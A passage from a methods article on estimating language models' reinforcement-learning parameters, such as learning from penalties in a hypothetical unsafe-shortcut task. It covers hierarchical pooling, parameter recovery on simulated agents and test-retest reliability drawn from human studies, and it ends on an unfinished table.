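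The variance between wordings could be large. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes a test of moral dilemmas in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of a language model's preferences. If learning rates are similarly sensitive to wording, adding runs under one prompt soon stops improving the estimate of the language model's average learning rate across wordings. With the earlier numbers (a standard error of 0.2 per run and a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs), 200 runs under one wording give the average learning rate for that wording with a standard error of 0.016. If wordings also have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error for the average across wordings is still 0.10. Spreading the same 200 runs over 20 wordings reduces it to 0.03.

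Some safety researchers already count related answers together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats each prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, and calculates that counting every answer separately would have inflated one measurement's effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Hierarchical models can represent all of these levels at once. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits such models to AI test scores, including tests with fewer than 20 results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used the same software to compare four ways of calculating uncertainty. Methods that ignored the levels gave biased estimates, which could make language models appear to differ when they did not. On a benchmark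 for agents, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results. These comparisons used success rates, which are much easier to estimate than learning rates.

### Too few language models at the top

No statistical method can make up for a shortage of language models. Suppose a study estimates each model's learning rate perfectly and finds a standard deviation of 0.10 between models. If the rates follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.05 to 0.63 with three models, from 0.06 to 0.29 with five, and from 0.08 to 0.15 with 20. The upper limit for three models exceeds 0.5, the largest standard deviation possible for a quantity between 0 and 1.

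*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests using about 20 language models to estimate this variance stably, though it warns that no single cutoff is always safe. With fewer than five, it recommends treating the results as descriptions of the models tested. Even with 11 to 20 models, *GYROval* (2026) puts the false-positive rate of a nominal 5% test at 8% to 12%. The effective number of models is also smaller than the count when some of them are related. Zhang and colleagues tested six language models, but these were pairs from three companies, and two models from the same company may share much of their training.

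Pooling across so few versions is especially risky for safety claims. Suppose earlier versions had an average α− of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 16 runs of a new version give 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The pooled estimate is 0.10, so the new version appears to learn from penalties at twice the rate estimated from its own runs. The more a new version differs from its predecessors, the further pooling moves its estimate toward theirs. With three or five versions, it is safer to pool runs and wordings within each version but not across versions.

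## Testing recovery on simulated choices

The true parameter values behind real trajectories are unknown, so researchers can't directly check how far off their estimates are. Parameter recovery instead tests the fitting method on simulated agents whose parameter values the researchers chose. If the method returns the wrong values for agents that follow the equations exactly, researchers have little reason to trust its estimates for a language model.

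### The procedure

1. Draw true values for every parameter in the learning model.
2. Simulate an agent with those values on the exact task, with the same reward schedule and the real number of choices and runs. The agent has to respond to the outcomes of its own choices, not to a history copied from a language model.
3. Fit the simulated choices with the code that will fit the real ones, including the same limits, priors, starting points and pooling.
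4. Compare the estimates with the true values, and repeat with many new simulations.

*Parameter Recovery*, a tutorial for the CPM Python library, which fits such models, works through these steps for a two-option task. It uses one version of the learning model to simulate choices by sampling from the model's predicted probabilities, and another for fitting, which reads the choices from the data. The data file lists the reward each option would have given on each trial, because a simulated agent will often choose an option that the real participant did not.

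Some estimates in this tutorial are exactly at the search limits, even though most of the true values come from the middle of the allowed ranges. The tutorial allows α between 0 and 1 and β between 0 and 10. Among the first five simulated participants in its output, one has an estimated α of 1 and another has an estimated β of 10. A researcher should report how often this happens and keep those estimates in the comparison, because dropping them would make recovery look better than it will be on real data.

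### More than a correlation

The usual summary of a recovery test is the correlation between true and estimated values. In this invented example, the correlation is a perfect 1:

| Simulated agent | True α− | Estimated α− | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.4 |

Every estimate is double the true value, which doesn't matter if the researcher only wants to rank the agents. But if the shortcut starts giving 0 every time, agent A needs about seven more tries to halve its estimate of the shortcut's value, while the fitted α− implies about three. A safety claim based on these estimates that an agent learns quickly enough from penalties would be wrong.

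The bias, or average error, is 0.25 here, which makes the problem obvious. Bias alone is not enough, because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. They do not cancel in the root-mean-square error, which is 0.27 here.

Interval coverage is the share of simulations in which the reported interval contains the true value. For 95% intervals it should be close to 95%, and a much lower figure means the study's intervals are too narrow. Coverage can be close to 95% on average but much lower for unusual agents. In the earlier pooling example, the pooled 95% intervals contain the true learning rate in 95% of runs overall, but in only about 5% of runs whose true rate is 0.6, twice the group mean. If the unusual agents are the ones that matter for safety, the researcher should calculate coverage for them separately.

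Correlating the estimation errors of different parameters is also worthwhile. Because α and β trade off, a fit that overestimates α will often underestimate β. A paper might then report that one language model learns faster and chooses more erratically than another, when a single estimation error produced both differences. This check requires simulated data, where the true values are known.

### The range of true values

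A recovery correlation depends heavily on how widely the true values vary. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, then

r = σ_true / √(σ_true² + σ_error²)

where σ_true is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_error that of the errors. Suppose that estimates of α have a standard error of 0.1. If the researcher draws true values evenly from 0 to 1, the correlation is 0.94, which most readers would call excellent. In the bandit study by Wang and colleagues, the group learning rates with two equally good planets lay between 0.09 and 0.22. With true values spread evenly over that range, the correlation is 0.35, although the estimates are exactly as precise as before.

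Errors may also be larger when choices are nearly deterministic, as those of language models tend to be. How precisely a choice measures the log-odds depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the options. This is 0.25 when the agent is undecided and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so an agent at 0.99 has to make about 25 times as many choices for the same precision. An agent that rarely takes the shortcut is nearly deterministic on almost every trial. Recovery can also fail when choices are very noisy. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* reports reliable recovery for its model of contrast judgments when the noise added to decisions is low to moderate.

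The remedy is to draw the true values from the region where the real estimates fall. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*. They fitted five parameters to each of 96 people's note-by-note recall of melodies, then used each person's fitted values as the true values for a simulated participant and ran the same fitting procedure on the simulated recall. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between the true and recovered values ranged from 0.56 to 0.73 across the five parameters. Without ties, a τ of 0.56 means the estimates put 78% of pairs of participants in the right order. They also checked that relatively few fitted values lay at the edges of the search range. For a language model, the equivalent is to fit some pilot runs first and simulate from those estimates.

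Zhou and colleagues' method can overstate recovery because separate estimates are noisy and vary more than the true values do. In the pooling example, the true standard deviation is 0.1, but the separate estimates have a standard deviation of 0.22. Using them as true values would give a recovery correlation of 0.75, when the correlation in the real study is only 0.45. Pooled estimates vary too little, with a standard deviation of 0.045, and using them would give a correlation of 0.22. It is better to draw new values from a distribution with the group mean and spread that a hierarchical model estimates. Zhou and colleagues used separate maximum likelihood estimates, so their rank correlations are probably somewhat too high. They also report only a rank correlation for each parameter, which would stay the same if every estimate were twice as large.

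The second precaution is that when estimates pile up at a limit in the original fit, the researcher should widen the limit, refit, and draw some true values from well beyond the original range. Wang and colleagues' bandit study reports no recovery test. If someone ran one using its fitted values, with β just under the limit of 5, the estimates would come back near 5 and recovery would look almost perfect, even if the language models' real β was 14 or 40.

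### Published recoveries

The most relevant published numbers for penalties come from *BioLLMAgent* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulates human choices in the Iowa Gambling Task. It combines a learning model with fixed deck preferences obtained from a language model. The learning model has separate learning rates for gains and losses, and weights for perseveration and for how often a deck wins. The paper tests recovery for groups of amphetamine users, heroin users and healthy people.

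| Parameter | Lowest correlation of the three groups | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for gains | 0.615 | 0.676 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.680 | 0.687 |
| Decay of perseveration | 0.664 | 0.711 |
| Weight on win frequency | 0.841 | 0.871 |
| Perseveration weight | 0.905 | 0.924 |

Zuo and colleagues recovered the perseveration and frequency weights well, with every correlation above 0.84. They recovered the learning parameters less well, though all the correlations were above 0.61. They call this acceptable, which seems generous for a claim about an individual. A claim about penalties depends on the learning rate for losses, which had a correlation of 0.687, so true differences account for less than half of the variance in its estimates. Recovery could also have been harder if their five core parameters had included an inverse temperature, because it can trade off with the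 learning rates.

These correlations apply to parameter values typical of people, so they don't establish that the same parameters can be recovered from a language model's choices. The parameters remained identifiable when the language model's fixed preferences had a weight of up to 0.3 in each decision, but recovery got worse at higher weights. A strong preference for the approved action could also make recovery worse in a safety task, because choices depend less on learning when a fixed preference largely determines them.

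In simulations of a bandit task with four options and drifting rewards, longer runs improved recovery. The recovery correlations for inverse temperature, perseveration and a bonus for uncertain options were between 0.82 and 0.87 with 100 choices per simulated agent, and between 0.94 and 0.96 with 500. This roughly matches the formula for r if the variance of the errors is inversely proportional to the number of choices, in which case a correlation of 0.82 at 100 choices should rise to about 0.95 at 500. By the same reasoning, Zuo and colleagues' learning rate for losses would need nearly 500 trials instead of 100 to reach a correlation of 0.9. It would probably need more, because later trials in a gambling task with fixed payoffs contain fewer surprises.

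The drifting bandit is less useful for testing the recovery of learning rates. Its learning model is a Kalman filter, which tracks how uncertain each option's value is and learns faster about the more uncertain ones. The simulations gave the filter the true statistics of the drift, so there was no learning rate to recover. The true parameter values came from people, and recovery was still good among the quarter of simulated agents with the noisiest choices, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.94. But the simulations deliberately left out agents that always take the option with the highest value, which many language models come close to doing. Such agents' choices contain too little information to tell them apart.

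Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, tested recovery using parameter values fitted to language models. In their task, an agent presses buttons to find the one that most often shows red, then names it. The presses earn no reward, so this is not reward learning, but the fitted model includes a tendency to repeat the last press. For each language model, they simulated choices from its fitted values and refitted them 15 times, using three splits of the data and five starting points. They plot the results but give no summary numbers.

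Recovery tests provide little information about perseveration in some of these language models. Guiomar and colleagues limited the repetition parameter to values between 0.05 and 3, and at least seven of the fits gave exactly 0.05, including those for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 mini. The lower limit rules out both no habit and a tendency to alternate, so the fit would return 0.05 for a language model of either kind. Simulating choices from 0.05 and refitting with the same limit cannot reveal this error. Each fit also used 1,400 games, or about 13,000 choices, so good recovery with that much data would not imply good recovery from a run of 100 choices.

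### When the fitted model is wrong

The simulated agents in a recovery test follow the fitted model's equations exactly, so recovery can be perfect even for a model that describes no real agent. For example, suppose a simulated agent has α = 0.3, β = 4, no habit and a constant preference for the approved action of c = 3. It starts with both estimates at 0, so it takes the shortcut 4.7% of the time. One rewarded shortcut raises the log-odds of taking it again to 4 × 0.3 − 3 = −1.8, which triples the probability to 14%.

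A model without c cannot represent this, because it predicts that an agent will repeat a first rewarded shortcut at least half the time, whatever the values of α and β. Its closest prediction to 14% is 50%, which requires setting α or β to 0, so that rewards have no effect on the agent. The model might still do very well on a recovery test, because none of its simulated agents would prefer to follow the rule.

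One stronger check is to simulate choices from a richer model and fit a simpler one, as Sugawara and Katahira did when they left habit out of the fit. The richer model should include whatever processes the researcher suspects, such as occasional lapses or a preference for the approved action. The researcher then varies the strength of one process and checks whether the estimates of the other parameters change. In a simple example of fitting the wrong model, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* fits a model that only repeats its last choice to data from a simulated value learner. The fit returns a probability of repeating, although the simulated learner has no habit.

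This check covers only the processes that the researcher thinks to simulate. A second check uses a real language model with a known tendency. For example, the prompt might tell the model to repeat its last choice unless the other option has clearly given more reward, with the instruction worded at several strengths. If the fit works, φ should rise with the strength of the instruction and α− should hardly change. With a prompt, the researcher knows only which way φ should move, not its true value. To test whether the fit recovers specific values, the researcher could fine-tune an open-weight language model on choices from simulated agents with known parameters, then fit the model's own choices and compare the results with those parameters.

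The researcher first has to confirm that the language model has acquired the intended tendency. Zuo and colleagues told four language models to choose evenly among the four decks and measured the standard deviation of the resulting choice probabilities, which is 0 for even choices and 0.433 for always choosing the same deck. The instruction reduced it from 0.125 to 0.017 for GPT-4o and from 0.282 to 0.062 for DeepSeek, but only from 0.433 to 0.414 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and from 0.222 to 0.218 for a Gemma model with 27 billion. A researcher who assumed that these last two models had complied would have mistaken their noncompliance for a failure of the fit. Newer language models may follow such instructions better, which is easy to check by counting their choices. Fine-tuned models need a further test with altered rewards, because Xie's fine-tuned Llama predicted choices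 well while relying little on the reward record.

### A recovery plan for the shortcut task

For the shortcut task, it is important to test how parameter recovery changes as unsafe choices become rare. The plan is to simulate agents that take the shortcut on 1%, 10% and 40% of trials, using the constant c to set the rate. Each run has 100 choices. The approved action always gives a reward of 0, and the shortcut gives 1 or −1 with equal probability.

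The figures below come from arithmetic on the learning equations, not from simulations or language models. They assume β = 4, no habit, and starting estimates of 0.

| Unsafe rate | c | Runs with no penalty | Chance of a shortcut after one penalty, if α− = 0.3 | If α− = 0.03 | Choices needed to tell these apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 61% | 0.3% | 0.9% | about 740 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.6% | 3.2% | 9.0% | about 74 |
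| 40% | 0.4 | practically none | 17% | 37% | about 19 |

The last column uses the same log-likelihood margin as before (1.92) and counts only choices made after a first penalty and before the next shortcut. It also assumes the researcher already knows β and c, so the real requirements are higher.

At 1%, estimating α− separately for each run should be nearly useless. In 61% of runs the agent never receives a penalty, so its choices contain no information about α−. In the other runs, the first penalty comes about halfway through on average, which leaves about 50 choices that can inform the estimate. Collecting 740 such choices would take nearly 40 runs. Fitting 200 runs together might therefore separate an α− of 0.3 from one of 0.03, but separating 0.3 from 0.15 would take about 2,900 such choices, even if everything else were known. At 10%, fitting a few dozen runs together should give a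 usable estimate, and at 40% a handful of runs may be enough.

Habit may be easier to recover than learning from penalties when unsafe choices are rare. If the estimated values are equal, an agent without a habit (c = 4.6, φ = 0) and an agent with one (c = 2.6, φ = 2) both take the shortcut 1% of the time after an approved action. After a shortcut, the first repeats it 1% of the time and the second 36%. About five shortcuts would be enough to distinguish them, though a much weaker habit would require many more.

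Lapses are a bigger threat when an agent takes the shortcut on only 1% of trials. An agent that chooses at random between two options on 2% of trials reaches that rate through lapses alone. Penalties do not affect those random choices, so fitting a model without a lapse rate could make a careful but slightly erratic agent look like one that ignores penalties. The plan should therefore include simulated agents that take the shortcut only when they lapse.

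For each unsafe rate, the researcher could combine three values of α− (0.03, 0.1 and 0.3), three of φ (0, 1 and 2) and two of β (4 and 20), adjusting c each time to keep the unsafe rate on target. This gives 18 combinations per unsafe rate and 54 in total. If each combination has 200 simulated datasets, each with as many runs as the real study, the standard error of a 95% coverage figure is about 1.5 percentage points. The researcher should report bias, error size and coverage separately for each combination, because the wide range of true values would inflate a single correlation across all 54.

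The same simulations can test changes to the design. For example, the earlier remedy, inserting a penalized shortcut at the start of every run, would leave 99 informative choices in each run. At an unsafe rate of 1%, collecting the 740 choices would then take about eight runs instead of nearly 40.

The researcher should decide in advance how to interpret each result. If α− can be recovered at a 40% shortcut rate but not at 1%, and the real language model takes the shortcut 1% of the time, the researcher should report that rate with its uncertainty and make no claim about learning from penalties. If recovery fails even at 40%, the cause is probably something other than a shortage of penalties, and the researcher should look for a fault in the task or the code before paying for real runs.

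## Measuring the parameters again

A simulated agent's learning rate stays fixed, but a person's or a language model's may change. A fitting method that recovers simulated agents' parameters very well can therefore still give a different answer for a person or a model a month later. Researchers have to measure the same agents twice and check how closely the results agree, which psychologists call test-retest reliability. Several groups have done this with people's learning parameters since 2023, and their reliability estimates range from excellent to below zero.

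### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ_between is the standard deviation of the stable differences between units, and σ_within is the standard deviation of everything that changes between measurements of the same unit, including estimation error. Units are the things the researcher wants to tell apart, which are people in psychology and usually language models here.

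Suppose the stable learning rates of a group of language models have a standard deviation of 0.1, and repeated measurements of each model also have a standard deviation of 0.1. The ICC is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.5. In a second group, the measurements are just as precise, but the stable rates have a standard deviation of only 0.02. The ICC falls to 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.01), or about 0.04, because the models are too similar for the measurements to rank them reliably. Likewise, the near-zero ICC for β in the bandit study did not mean that β was noisy, since nearly every estimate was at the upper limit. A study should report both standard deviations along with the ICC.

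Conversely, adding one small, outdated model to a set of similar ones can raise the ICC considerably without making the similar ones easier to tell apart.

Averaging over n measurements divides σ²_within by n. With 100 runs per model, the ICC for the second group rises from 0.04 to 0.0004/(0.0004 + 0.0001), or 0.8. A language model can easily repeat the same task a hundred times, which few people would do.

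### How unreliability weakens correlations

Low reliability matters for safety claims because it hides relations with other measures. If the errors in two measures are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

For example, a fitted learning rate might have a reliability of 0.4 and a safety test a reliability of 0.8. A true correlation of 0.5 between them would then appear as 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.28. A researcher needs about 29 language models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, but about 96 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.28.

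Researchers sometimes reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation, but this requires a good estimate of the reliability. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, report a reliability of 0.45 for one parameter, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.65. If that parameter had an observed correlation of 0.28 with the safety test, the true correlation could be from about 0.4 to 0.7, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 0.28.

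### People measured twice

*Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) is the human study closest to the work on language models. Its reversal task had the same three reward states, rule for changing state and number of trials (250) as the task Wang, Ward and Zhang gave to DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.2. Forty-seven people did the reversal task twice, five weeks apart, and another 69 did a bandit task with 160 choices.

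In the reversal task, hierarchical fits gave an ICC of 0.61 for inverse temperature, 0.56 for the learning rate after losses and about 0.01 for the learning rate after gains. A person's learning rate after gains in the first session therefore did not predict their rate in the second. In the bandit task, the ICC was 0.42 for inverse temperature and 0.22 for both learning rates.

Schaaf and colleagues then simulated agents whose parameters never changed and measured them twice in the same way. In the reversal task, these agents had ICCs of 0.90 for inverse temperature, 0.83 for losses and 0.58 for gains. Estimation noise would therefore explain only part of the shortfall in people, and they conclude that people's learning had changed between sessions. This is plausible, but the simulated agents followed the equations exactly, and people may not have. Someone who stops learning halfway through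 and sticks with one option could get unstable estimates even if they used the same strategy in both sessions.

The figure of 0.58 also matters for language models, because it means one run of this task measures α+ poorly even for a perfectly stable agent. Wang, Ward and Zhang had 200 runs per condition, which largely removes that noise from their averages.

Mkrtchian and colleagues got better results from 50 people tested twice, two weeks apart. On each of 200 trials, people chose among four slot machines whose chances of a win and of a loss drifted separately. The learning rates for reward and punishment had ICCs of 0.60 and 0.63 among the 47 people with usable fits. The lapse rate had an ICC of 0.01, but it hardly varied between people and the fit recovered it poorly, so the low ICC doesn't show that people's lapse rates changed.

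In the largest study, *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues, 2023), 384 people played a game version of the task in which they picked medicines to fight a virus. They played 9,729 runs of 150 choices each, at least two hours apart. The ICC was 0.23 for the learning rate after wins and 0.53 for the rate after losses. Before each run, players also rated their stress and happiness, and the ICCs of those ratings were 0.46 for stress and 0.40 for happiness. Few people would call stress level a trait, but it was about as stable as the learning rate after losses.

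Players also improved with practice. Their learning rate for losses fell over successive runs, and the agreement between each run's estimates and those from the player's other runs rose until about the seventh run. Averaging runs would also make the estimates more reliable. If all runs were equally reliable, averaging seven would raise an ICC from 0.23 to 0.68, or from 0.53 to 0.89.

The task most like a tempting shortcut comes from Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023), *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*. One option usually gave more rewards but sometimes triggered a recording of a scream, and the other never triggered the scream. The learning parameters had looked good by every earlier check, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 between true and recovered values and 0.61 to 0.85 between estimates from the two halves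 of one session. When 57 people repeated the task at least ten days later, most measures had reliabilities between 0.40 and 0.77, but the reliability of the learning rate for punishment was −0.45.

This figure is a correlation between sessions, which, unlike a share of variance, can be negative. It means that people who learned quickly from the scream in the first session tended to learn slowly from it in the second. Yamamori and colleagues suggest three explanations: practice may have changed how people learned from the scream, people set their own volume and may have set it differently between sessions, and screams were rarer than rewards. The last explanation is the most relevant to a shortcut task, because a well-behaved agent receives few penalties.

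### Practice, and a redesign that reduced it

The clearest evidence on practice comes from Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*. Participants used feedback in the form of points to learn which robots to repair by pressing a key and which to leave alone. The Pavlovian bias is the tendency to act when a reward is available and to hold back when a punishment is possible, even when this is the wrong response. Earlier studies of this kind of task had found low reliability, including a correlation of 0.10 between measurements of the Pavlovian bias taken 6 to 18 months apart.

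In the first experiment, 103 people saw each of eight robots for 30 trials and were invited back after 3, 14 and 28 days. They were right on 85% of trials in the first session and close to perfect afterwards. Every robot that needed repair had a counterpart that did not, so people could work out some answers by elimination, and comments from several participants suggested they had. The rank correlation between sessions was only 0.40 for the reward learning rate, and 0.40 and 0.47 for the two Pavlovian biases.

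The second experiment used 24 robots for 8 to 12 trials each. Robots were no longer guaranteed to have a counterpart, so people had to keep learning from outcomes throughout. Among 110 new participants, the same three correlations were 0.85, 0.71 and 0.69. Zorowitz and colleagues also changed the colors, symbols and timing, so the improvement may not all come from the new trial structure. This experiment is still the best evidence that a task can be redesigned to measure the same parameters more reliably.

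| Study | Choices per session | Time between sessions | Learning rate for gains or rewards | Learning rate for losses or punishments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schaaf and colleagues, bandit | 160 | 5 weeks | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Schaaf and colleagues, reversal | 250 | 5 weeks | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Mkrtchian and colleagues | 200 | 2 weeks | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Neuser and colleagues | 150 | 2 hours or more | 0.23 | 0.53 |
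| Yamamori and colleagues | 200 | 10 days or more | 0.40 to 0.77 | −0.45 |
| Zorowitz and colleagues, first task | 240 | 3 to 28 days | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Zorowitz and colleagues, redesigned task | 240 | 3 to 14 days | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The first four rows are ICCs. The fifth gives correlations estimated jointly from both sessions, and the last two give rank correlations.

### Why the findings disagree

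The time between sessions explains little. The game had the shortest minimum gap, and its learning rate for wins was still among the least reliable.

The fitting method matters much more. In the reversal task, Schaaf and colleagues got an ICC for inverse temperature of about 0.01 when they fitted each person separately by maximum likelihood, and 0.61 when they fitted the same choices hierarchically. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* (Williams, FitzGibbon and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in 150 people who did a reversal task twice, about 12.5 days apart. The best-fitting model had good to excellent reliability when fitted with a prior estimated from the whole group, but poor reliability when fitted by maximum likelihood. Neuser and colleagues fitted every run separately by maximum likelihood, which probably explains some of their low figures.

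The choice of learning model also affects reliability. In the reversal task, allowing the model to update the unchosen option halved the ICC of the learning rate for losses, from 0.56 to 0.28. A parameter's reliability therefore depends on the combination of task, learning model and fitting method.

The studies also use similar names for different quantities. Schaaf et al. and Neuser et al. fitted separate learning rates after wins and after losses, which are close to α+ and α− here. In the robot task, the "punishment" rate applies to every outcome for robots that can only lose points, including the better of the two outcomes. In the scream task, it applies to a separate estimate of how likely the scream is. A reliability of 0.73 for one of these rates is therefore weak evidence about the reliability of the others.

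Different reliability statistics can also give different values for the same parameter. For one of the Pavlovian biases in the first robot experiment, the rank correlation was 0.40 but the ICC was 0.65. The labels vary too. Schaaf and colleagues call any ICC below 0.5 "poor", while several of the other studies draw that line at 0.4, so an ICC of 0.45 would be poor in one paper and fair in another.

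Many of these samples are also small. Williams and colleagues simulated pairs of sessions to find how many people a study needs to estimate the share of variance between people to within 0.05 of the true value. A typical learning parameter required 68 people for 80% confidence and 124 for 95%. The reversal, slot-machine and scream studies each retested fewer than 60. The simulations also confirmed that the ICC closely follows the variance between people, so a study of similar people will tend to report lower reliability than one of a mixed group.

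Fitted parameters were not always more stable than simple counts of choices. In Mkrtchian and colleagues' study, the share of choices that people repeated had ICCs of 0.46 after a win and 0.54 after a loss, about the same as the model's parameters. In Schaaf and colleagues' reversal task, staying after wins had an ICC of 0.62, higher than that of any parameter in the hierarchical fits. But in the virus game, the average score had an ICC of 0.10, lower than that of every fitted parameter.

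### Fitting both sessions together

Mkrtchian and colleagues found higher reliability when they fitted both sessions in one hierarchical model, with the correlation between sessions as an extra unknown, than when they fitted each session separately and then correlated the estimates. The reliability of the learning rate for punishment rose from 0.63 to 0.85, and that of the learning rate for reward from 0.60 to 0.71.

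The joint model estimates the correlation between people's underlying parameters across sessions, allowing for the uncertainty in each estimate, while the separate fits give the correlation between the estimates themselves. If both sessions are equally noisy, the figures for punishment imply that about three-quarters of the variance in a single session's estimates reflects real differences between people on that day (0.63/0.85 = 0.74).

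The joint figure is the relevant one for whether learning from penalties is a lasting trait. But a researcher judging a new language model from one batch of runs needs the lower figure, which measures the reliability of estimates from a single batch.

Mkrtchian and colleagues took the correlation directly from the joint model, because correlating each person's two estimates from that model would inflate the reliability through shrinkage.

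Joint fitting doesn't always improve reliability. When Schaaf and colleagues jointly fitted their more complex model, the ICC of the learning rate for losses rose only from 0.28 to 0.37 in the reversal task and fell from 0.26 to 0.03 in the bandit task. With simulated agents that never changed, the joint model gave correlations above 0.98, so it can detect stability.

Mkrtchian and colleagues also tested stability by using each person's parameters from the first session to predict their choices two weeks later. The predictions gave the actual choices an average probability of 42%, compared with 25% for guessing among four machines. This was better than predictions from other people's parameters, but not significantly better than predictions from the group average. A fitted model can therefore predict future choices well above chance even if individual parameters add almost nothing to the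 group average. This test would suit language models well, since a researcher can compare predictions from a language model's own parameters with predictions from the average for all the models tested.

### What counts as a retest for a language model

Researchers can measure the same person again after two weeks, but they have no such way to match up runs. All runs of one language model under one prompt are interchangeable, so run 17 from Monday has no counterpart on Tuesday. The unit they measure twice therefore has to be something that persists, such as a language model or a language model with a particular persona. For each unit, they compare one batch of runs with another.

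Fresh conversations remove the practice effects that troubled the robot study, provided the researcher has switched off any feature that saves memories between conversations. Fatigue, mood and a changed volume setting are no longer concerns either. What remains is a choice about what to vary:

| What changes in the retest | What a stable value would support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only the runs | There are enough runs to measure the parameter under this exact prompt | Repeats any peculiarity of the prompt |
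| Wording of the instructions | The value doesn't depend on one phrasing | The rule and the rewards must keep the same meaning |
| Labels and positions of the actions | The value reflects outcomes more than names | Familiar or meaningful labels may still affect choices |
| Sampling or reasoning settings | The value holds across different ways of using the model | β should change with the sampling temperature |
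| Date | The service behind the model's name has not changed in a way that matters | With stored weights and fixed software, this only repeats the runs |
| Model version | The claim also applies to the new release | The new version may have seen the task in training |

Agreement between identical reruns is the easiest result to get and supports the weakest claim. Suppose the learning rates of a set of language models have a standard deviation of 0.1. Each wording also shifts each model's rate by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. If a researcher averages 100 runs per model, the variation between runs adds a variance of 0.04/100, or 0.0004, to each average.

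If the second batch uses the same prompt, the ICC is

(0.01 + 0.01) / (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0004) = 0.98

If it uses a new wording, the ICC is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0004) = 0.49

The identical rerun repeats each model's reaction to the wording, so the calculation counts that reaction as a stable difference between models. Even with unlimited runs, the ICC across wordings would only reach 0.50 if each batch used one wording. If the researcher instead spreads each batch of 100 runs over 20 wordings, with 20 new ones for the second batch, the ICC rises to 0.92 without adding runs.

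The 0.49 is also the figure to use when relating the parameter to behavior under other prompts. Even with a perfectly reliable safety measure, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35. A researcher who used the 0.98 instead would expect to see almost 0.5, and might wrongly conclude from the 0.35 that the true correlation was weak.

The wording effects in this example are invented, but the label effects described by Austin and colleagues and by Lin suggest that real wording effects can be large. Researchers should also retest with new wording before claiming that the value would hold in a different task.

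### Sampling and reasoning settings

Before retesting at a different sampling temperature, the researcher should predict how the parameters will change, because not every change indicates instability. Under the simplified relation β = k/T, halving the sampling temperature T doubles β, so five language models with β values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 would then have values of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. The models would keep their order, and the correlation between the two sets of values would be exactly 1. But Mkrtchian and colleagues and Williams and colleagues both used a form of the ICC that requires the values themselves to match, and it would be only 0.48. The researcher should therefore compare βT across settings, or state that the claim concerns only the order of the models.

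The bandit study by Wang, Ward and Zhang can't test this prediction because it caps β at 5. A useful retest would raise that cap, include a perseveration weight, and check whether α and φ stay the same while β changes.

The effects of reasoning settings are harder to predict. In the drifting-reward task that Zhang and colleagues used, a prompt to think out loud raised the fitted preference for uncertain options in Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 but not in GPT-4o mini. The prompt didn't make GPT-4o mini's choices less random either. A setting that affects only some models can change how the models rank, and no simple conversion such as βT will restore the original order.

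A change in settings can also show up in the wrong parameter. Zhang and colleagues fitted their learning model to standard bandit algorithms whose workings they knew. One of these algorithms always picks the option with the highest sum of estimated value and an uncertainty bonus, so it does not explore at random. When they increased the weight on the bonus, the fitted β fell steadily, as if the algorithm's choices had become more random. A language model that favors uncertain options more strongly at a higher reasoning setting might likewise appear to choose more randomly.

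### New versions

Comparing successive versions of a model tests whether a claim about one release also holds for the next. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a gambling task to four older OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). Each model completed 30 sessions of 90 choices between a certain amount and a gamble with even odds. The instructions stated the odds, so the models had nothing to learn and the fit had no learning rate. Its parameters were inverse temperature, risk aversion, loss aversion (how much more losses count than gains), and two biases toward or away from gambling regardless of the options' values.

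Inverse temperature rose with every version, so choices became more consistent. Loss aversion fell, and by GPT-4.1 losses counted as much as gains or slightly less. Risk aversion did not differ significantly between versions.

The published test statistics are enough to calculate an ICC, with the versions as units and the sessions as repeated measurements. With 30 sessions per version, the ICC of a single session is (F − 1)/(F − 1 + 30), where F is the ratio of variation between versions to variation within them.

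| Measure | F | ICC of one session | Reliability of the mean of 30 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
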